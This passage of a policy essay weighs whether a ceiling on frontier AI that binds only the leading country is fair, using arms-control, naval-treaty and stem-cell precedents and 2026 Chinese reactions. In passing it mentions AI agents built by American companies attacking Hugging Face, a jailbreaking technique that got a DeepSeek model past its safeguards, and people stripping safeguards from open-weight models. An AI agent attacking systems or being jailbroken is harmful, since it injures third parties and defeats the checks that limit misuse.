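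In return, Japan also received an American promise not to fortify the island of Guam, which the US Navy had planned to make into a forward base, according to Weapons and Warfare. The American west coast is at least 5,000 miles from the western Pacific, so a smaller Japanese fleet operating near home could hope to match a larger American one at the end of a long voyage. The ratio would have been worth much less to Japan if the United States had built the base.

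France ended up with the lowest rank, tied with Italy. It had demanded 350,000 tons but accepted half that, partly because of concessions on cruisers and submarines. Those concessions also left room for competition in smaller ships.

In 1930 the powers extended the building holiday by giving up their right to start replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936, according to the treaty text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. But many Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage from the start, and resented the lower figure as a mark of inferior status. That grievance, the usual objection to fixing countries' relative strength, won more support in the following years. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

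Japan did not close the gap in capital ships while the treaty was in force, and the openly unequal agreement lasted almost fifteen years, much longer than the test moratorium and three times as long as the Interim Agreement. Near-equality was not necessary for an agreement, because Japan expected to do worse without one and the leader gave it something else of value. Japan, the lower-ranked state, was also the one that ended the agreement, as the parity argument would predict.

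### Stem cell research after 2001

The American restrictions on stem cell research involved no treaty or military rival, but unlike the other cases, they allow a comparison with what might have happened without them. In 1998 James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on human embryonic cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new ones.

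In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimate how much the policy slowed American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted the American and foreign papers that cited them separately. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American researchers had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy did not affect RNA interference, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two.

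The measure they want is

relative American output = (American growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cells) / (American growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference).

Suppose that after the policy, American citations of the stem cell papers rose by 20 percent and foreign citations doubled, while both doubled for the RNA interference papers. The ratio would be (1.2 ÷ 2) / (2 ÷ 2), or 0.6, meaning that American stem cell research was 40 percent below the level the comparison predicts. Furman and colleagues estimate this ratio with a regression that also adjusts for the year, each paper's age and how often it is usually cited.

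| Period | American output relative to the prediction |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002 to 2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004 to 2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically significant difference |

The policy can hardly explain most of the fall in 2001, since it came in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election had already discouraged researchers. They also warn that their method misses research that does not build on the original papers.

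The recovery began before much state money had arrived. The first state grants came from New Jersey in December 2005. Private donors gave sooner, especially to the best-known universities. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 it had received about $50 million from donors. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 percent on average and then recovered almost completely, while at other American institutions it fell by 46 percent and recovered only in part. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

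Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American researchers contributed to 34 percent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two findings are compatible because only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a large early loss would barely change the total for the whole period.

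No other country took the lead. Britain came second with 8 percent, followed by China with 6 percent and South Korea with 5. But the 34 countries with permissive rules did well as a group, producing 54 percent of papers in this field compared with only 37 percent in RNA interference. Their output also grew earlier than America's. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a real chance in the field. The American share did decline in deriving new cell lines, the work that the policy targeted most directly. American scientists compensated partly by working with foreigners, who co-wrote almost 30 percent of their papers on human embryonic stem cells.

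The policy lasted until March 2009, but the leader recovered before then because the policy left other sources of money open. A ban on training AI systems above a certain level would not let a company continue by finding a different investor.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Case | What outsiders could see | Speed of catch-up | What the follower could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Silos, but not the number of warheads in them | About two years, from a lag of nearly four | Little that it still needed |
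| Nuclear tests | Explosions in the atmosphere, but few preparations | Unknown | Little from a rival that had stopped |
| Capital ships | Ships under construction | None in capital ships under the treaty | Irrelevant, since it could not build more |
| Stem cells | Published research | American relative output lowest in 2003, level by 2007 | Published methods and existing cell lines |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but not what they train | About 9 to 12 months, by calculation | Published ideas, model outputs, stolen models |

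Silos were unusually easy to monitor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that satellites verified compliance and that each country promised not to interfere with the other's verification. In May 1972 the CIA counted 1,527 launchers in operation and 91 under construction, a total of 1,618, exactly the number the agreement allowed. Large data centres are similarly hard to hide, but satellite images cannot show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

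In that respect an AI system is more like a warhead than a silo. Norris and Cochran write that even American intelligence was not certain how many warheads the Soviet missiles carried. For their own estimates, they either assumed that each missile carried as many as it could or used the limits and counting rules from the treaties. An AI agreement could count data centres the same way, by assuming that each was training the most capable system its chips allowed. That would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also restrict data centres that only served customers. A looser rule that limited only the number of large data centres would encourage companies to look for training methods that produced better systems from the same chips, much as the United States improved its missiles after 1967 instead of adding launchers.

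AI is most like nuclear testing in how quickly a pause could end. Capital ships took years to build, so rivals could see a breach coming, whereas the Soviet Union conducted three tests within a week of announcing that it would resume testing. A company with idle or diverted chips and a finished plan could also restart training quickly, although the training would take longer than a nuclear test and gaining a useful lead might take months.

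How far the missile case applies to China depends mostly on the follower's ability to copy. The Soviet Union already had working missiles and could build more in its own factories, so it did not slow down when the United States stopped. China borrows more and is short of chips, so it could hardly speed up in the same way, at least during a short pause.

Of the past cases, stem cell research is the closest parallel to how AI developers copy one another. Foreign scientists could read the founding papers and work with some of the original cell lines, much as AI developers learn from published methods and downloadable models. Americans, in turn, kept up with the field by collaborating with laboratories abroad. A halted American AI company could likewise study any models that Chinese companies published.

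## Whether a limit that binds only the leader is fairer

When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Chinese researchers objected that they were still trying to catch up. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote on 11 September that people still building their careers, unlike those who already have resources, are in no position to pause. He argued that a general pause, which a market leader sees as a precaution, could close the frontier to a rising company before it has had a chance to compete. Two days later Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), who used to lead the Qwen team, complained of hearing that he should slow down just as he was trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax in Shanghai, asked why the Americans always had the right to define the game and change its rules. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported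 all three posts.

Their complaint is a form of the ladder-kicking critique, the charge that safety limits let states that are already ahead stop others from catching up. The image goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Friedrich List, who accused Britain of growing rich behind tariffs and then preaching free trade to everyone else. The critique can hold even if the danger is real, because a leader can sincerely fear its own technology and still benefit from limits imposed while it is ahead.

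Chinese state media made the same charge against Amodei in stronger terms. A Global Times editorial described his essay on pacing as "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A separate commentary in the newspaper accused him of trying to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (English version quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

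Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. All three complained about containment, but none described a limit that China would accept.

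Senior Chinese scientists were still objecting in December, at a forum in Hong Kong that universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore organised (谢 (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful figures with vested interests, to set the pace.

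### Whether a ceiling answers the complaint

Zhang objected to a general pause, which would stop Chinese developers along with everyone else. He wrote a day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he could not have been responding to its details. A ceiling at the American level would meet much of his objection, because Chinese companies could keep improving until they matched the best American systems. It would also meet Lin's objection for the nine to twelve months that catching up might take. Ronny He's objection would remain, since Americans would still have decided how high to set the ceiling and when to impose it.

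*'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested American laboratories, with their massive computing power, might perceive risks that Chinese ones cannot yet see. He concluded that Chinese developers might have to work faster until they could see them too. This argument suits a ceiling unusually well. Qian agreed with Xu's premise, saying that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their work is closer to the frontier.

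Under a ceiling, Chinese developers could advance until they saw the same problems and would then have to stop. Xu said only that China should balance developing AI against managing its risks, not that its developers would stop. He also has a commercial interest, because Huawei designs the chips that Chinese companies would need to go faster.

A ceiling does less to help companies that are worried about winning customers. A paused American company could keep selling its existing models, and it would have perhaps a year without a better competing product before a Chinese rival reached the same level. It could also spend the revenue on more chips. Zhang's concern for companies still establishing themselves therefore applies even if they can reach the technical frontier.

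### One ceiling in place of fixed ranks

The simplest argument for a ceiling is that it sets the same limit for every state. A mutual pause instead fixes each state's rank, and many Japanese naval officers resented the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty for doing the same.

States under the same limit do not have equal means of reaching it. In January, Lin said that OpenAI was devoting a massive amount of computing power to research on the next generation of models, while Chinese companies used most of their resources just to meet customer demand. He asked whether innovation happens "in the hands of the rich, or the poor" (Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*). In a long enough pause, Chinese laboratories would probably reach the limit anyway. But the United States would still have more computing power when the pause ended, and would probably regain its lead.

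The leader also chooses the limit after reaching it. It could wait until it had the systems it most wanted, such as one that finds flaws in other countries' software, before proposing that everyone stop. The United States did something similar in 1958, when it completed a last series of nuclear tests just before the moratorium began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same problem about companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. American voters can at least replace a government that lets Anthropic set the pace, while China has no such remedy against a limit set by Washington.

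Others also cannot easily tell how advanced the leader's models are. Xu remarked that perhaps only the American laboratories know this. If negotiators set the ceiling at the best released model, the leader could keep a hidden advantage in unreleased ones. If they set it at the best unreleased model, China would have to trust American claims about that model or inspect it.

A rule based on a specific danger instead of a level would avoid some of this. Gao proposed restricting only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or independently rewrite their own goals. China could help write such a rule before anyone knew whose system it would stop, although the first system stopped would probably be American. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion in Hong Kong, pointed out the main difficulty, that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance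 when one will cross its limits. The leader might then already have the dangerous system when the rule took effect, and negotiators would again have to decide whether others could build one too.

### Who bears the cost

Another argument is that the burden of a pause should fall first on those who created the danger and gained most from it. People use the same principle in climate debates to ask more of countries that industrialised early. American companies built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they have far more revenue and capital than their Chinese rivals.

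In the earlier example, the leader has 100 points, the follower has 80, and each gains 20 points a year without a limit. The table compares how many points each would give up over two years under a ceiling.

| Arrangement | Leader / follower after two years | Points the leader gives up | Points the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 140 / 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual pause | 100 / 80 | 40 | 40 |
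| Ceiling at the leader's level | 100 / 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Unilateral pause by the leader | 100 / 120 | 40 | 0 |

Under a ceiling, the follower gives up 20 points less than the leader, which is the size of the original gap. Once the follower reaches the ceiling, the difference stops growing because the limit binds both equally. After five years the leader would have given up 100 points and the follower 80, so the burdens become proportionally closer the longer the pause lasts.

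A ceiling slows a follower that relies on copying even before the follower reaches it. In Gan's example, the follower takes twelve months to close a 20-point gap, but it would have gained 40 points in that time if the leader had kept going. It therefore loses 20 points of progress before the agreement forbids it to do anything. The follower can hardly call this unfair, since nobody owes it new models to copy, but the ceiling helps it less than it appears to.

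The principle that those who create a danger should bear the burden of it singles out the leader less clearly than it seems to. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, notes that only three of the top 13 Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. A company can therefore be months behind the frontier and still add to the risk of misuse.

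Stopping would also harm people outside the leading companies. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay would harm patients everywhere, including those in countries that did nothing to create the risk.

### Restraint as proof of good faith

Ma predicted that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A leader that stopped while its rival carried on would prove him wrong. The rival would have reason to believe the leader's fears were genuine, because a leader that cared only about its position would not give up part of its lead.

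But the rival must be able to see the sacrifice. Altman has said that OpenAI slowed its internal development and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because a company that holds back finished models looks much like one that has stopped building them.

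A rival may also suspect that a pause is selfish. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, told the Global Times that talk of slowing down was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. A leader that stopped training but kept building data centres would give him more grounds for suspicion, because it could restart with a large advantage.

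A longer stop is better evidence of the leader's motives, because the leader gives up its lead instead of only risking it. But the more a leader stands to lose, the more it will want a promise in return. If it stops only because the follower has promised to stop later, its decision reveals less about its motives than an unconditional stop would.

### Equality that helps nobody

If some people can see and others are blind, blinding the sighted would make everyone equal without helping anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases to present what he called the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, making some people worse off to bring them level with others must be good in one respect even when nobody gains, which many people find hard to accept.

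A ceiling can do the same thing. With no agreement, the leader and follower in the table would be at 120 and 100 after one year. With a ceiling, both would be at 100. The gap would close, but the follower would be no better off than without the agreement, and after two years it would be 20 points worse off.

One reply is that capability matters partly by comparison. If the leader's systems can break into the follower's power grid, stopping the leader's systems from improving makes the follower safer even if the follower's own systems stay the same. Philosophers call such goods *positional*, meaning that their value to one party depends on how much of them others have. For a positional good, levelling down does help the party that is behind. But the leader loses security, and many uses of AI are not positional. A new treatment is worth as much to Chinese patients whether or not American laboratories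 have a better model, and a long pause could delay it for patients in both countries.

Another reply is that equality is only one value among several, so someone can think that levelling down is better in one respect and still oppose it overall. This view is reasonable, but it limits the role of fairness in the case for a pause. If there is already a good reason to pause, fairness can help to decide between a ceiling and a mutual pause, but it cannot be that reason. Safety might be, because both countries gain if a pause prevents a catastrophe. But a mutual pause would bring the same gain and leave fewer highly capable systems in the world.

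### Countries without a frontier programme

The arguments so far concern two countries, but in *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) worries about the rest of the world. If access to advanced chips and frontier models comes to depend on alliances with Washington or Beijing, other countries may have to live within systems shaped largely by decisions they did not make. Closing the gap between the two powers would not give other countries a say in those decisions.

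A ceiling treats these countries better than a mutual pause would. A mutual pause would hold France at the level of its own best models, and a country that had never trained a large model could not start. Under a ceiling, both could build models up to the level the United States had reached, though few countries have the developers and chips to do so within a year or two.

The rest depend on other people's models. Kumari cites Fortune figures showing that Chinese open-source models made up 41 percent of downloads on the platform Hugging Face last year, more than American models did. By one measurement company's count, several Chinese models could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. These models would improve if Chinese companies caught up and kept publishing their models.

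But however large the gap between the United States and China, other countries would benefit just as much if an American company published an equally good model. They might even lose if China caught up, because Chinese companies that no longer trailed might have less reason to give their best models away. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted in the Global Times, Chinese companies compete on cost, openness and distribution, while the United States leads in capability.

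China presents itself as a champion of the Global South. President Xi has called for a framework for global AI governance among these countries, The Korea Times reports, and has urged the United Nations to take a leading role. But the new dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents include only Washington and Beijing. Two equal powers could set a ceiling that suits them and ignore everyone else, just as a single dominant power could. To be fair to other countries, an agreement would have to give them a say in setting the ceiling and dependable access to the models below it.

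### Equal standing and the character of governments

All these arguments treat fairness as something states owe each other. Anthropic holds that the character of a government matters more, and that democracies must lead. It argues that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. The Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech, and its security agencies have used facial recognition across Xinjiang. On this view, equality between states could be very unfair to people who live under an authoritarian one.

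A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not show that the country threatens others. The critic adds that Amodei himself considers the Chinese people the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. This is a good reply to anyone who infers foreign aggression from the form of government alone, but repression within China is still a reason not to help the Chinese government advance, even if it never threatens another country.

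That concern counts against a ceiling more than against a mutual pause, because a pause would leave Chinese systems where they are. It is also a weaker argument for a long American lead than it first appears. Chinese agencies already carry out surveillance with existing systems, so keeping China a year behind the frontier would not end it. And if the aim is to protect people from governments with too much power, an American lead needs limits too. Someone who gives this much weight to the character of governments can coherently reject equal standing with China, but can no longer argue that a ceiling is desirable because it treats the two states alike.

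### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei's proposal combines pacing with measures to keep China from getting advanced chips, renting data centres abroad or copying American models. If governments carried out these measures well, he expected them to slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. In May, Anthropic had set a target of a 12-to-24-month lead and said that productive talks with China were most likely when the American advantage was large.

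Suppose the leader is at 100 points, the follower is at 80, and each gains 20 points a year. The leader then halves its speed to 10 points a year, while the controls cut the follower's speed to five. After two years they are at 120 and 90. The leader has given up 20 points of progress and the follower 30, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 30. These speeds are invented, but any package that widens the lead while the leader slows down must take more progress from the follower than from the leader.

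Such a package lacks the fairness of a limit on the leader alone. It keeps the leader ahead, whereas a ceiling would let the other country catch up, and it puts the larger burden on the country that did less to create the frontier risks. The leader's restraint also cannot prove good faith, because Amodei would limit it to what the lead allows. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, made much the same point when he said that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation is needed while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

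Amodei defends the package on security grounds. He warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and if he is right, democracies could not safely slow down at all without the controls. That may be reason enough to adopt them. The measures differ in how much they take from China. When Anthropic protects its models from theft, China loses only what it had no right to. Chip controls are harder to defend as fair because they stop Chinese companies from buying equipment they could use for their own research.

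The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made the Cold War comparison in June, before Chinese state media did. It concerned an earlier essay, and it made the comparison because Amodei described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this approach to American policy since October 2022, when Washington imposed sweeping export controls to slow China while encouraging its own companies to lead. After four years of this policy, a Chinese official has reason to expect a new proposal for pacing to come with containment.

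In November, Amodei restated his international aim as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Washington could instead offer China some chips, or access to models below the ceiling, in return for inspections, much as it promised in 1922 not to fortify Guam. That would be fairer to China but would also help it catch up sooner.

### Whether fairness changes compliance

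No government has yet had to decide whether to comply with a limit on AI. Environmental treaties are the closest comparison, because some of them limited the richest countries first. They provide better evidence about which governments join than about which ones comply.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, resembles a limit that binds only the leader. Industrialised countries had to start cutting their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, while developing countries could wait ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but the exemption alone was not enough for China and India, which stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for substitutes.

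The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was closer to a unilateral pause. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing countries. Developing countries joined readily. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified the protocol. A leader may therefore stay out of an agreement it considers unfair, even if followers consider it fair.

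Fairness is hard to separate from self-interest in these cases, because terms that a government considers fairer are usually also better for it. The Soviet Union was far behind when it refused a freeze in 1964, so the freeze would have been both unequal and a bad bargain. Better evidence would be a state that rejected terms it found insulting even though they left it better off. Japan comes closest, since it abandoned a naval ratio that was probably better than it could have achieved in an open race. But its military ambitions had also grown by then, so resentment may not have been decisive.

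Laboratory experiments can separate the two motives more clearly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Many people turn down offers of less than about a fifth, although accepting would leave them richer. A government deciding whether to keep a treaty has far more at stake, and must answer to officials and voters who may disagree about what is fair.

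The Chinese reactions are also weak evidence about compliance. The researchers and engineers who objected in September do not decide Chinese policy, and they were responding to proposals that would have slowed them immediately. Zhipu announced that month that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and would put 60 percent towards its next GLM model and a fully self-training system. It had good commercial reasons for this, whatever it thought of Amodei.

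If fairness does affect compliance, negotiators will have to satisfy Americans too. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Both men would probably object to a ceiling because China could keep advancing while American companies waited, which is the same reason a follower would find it attractive.
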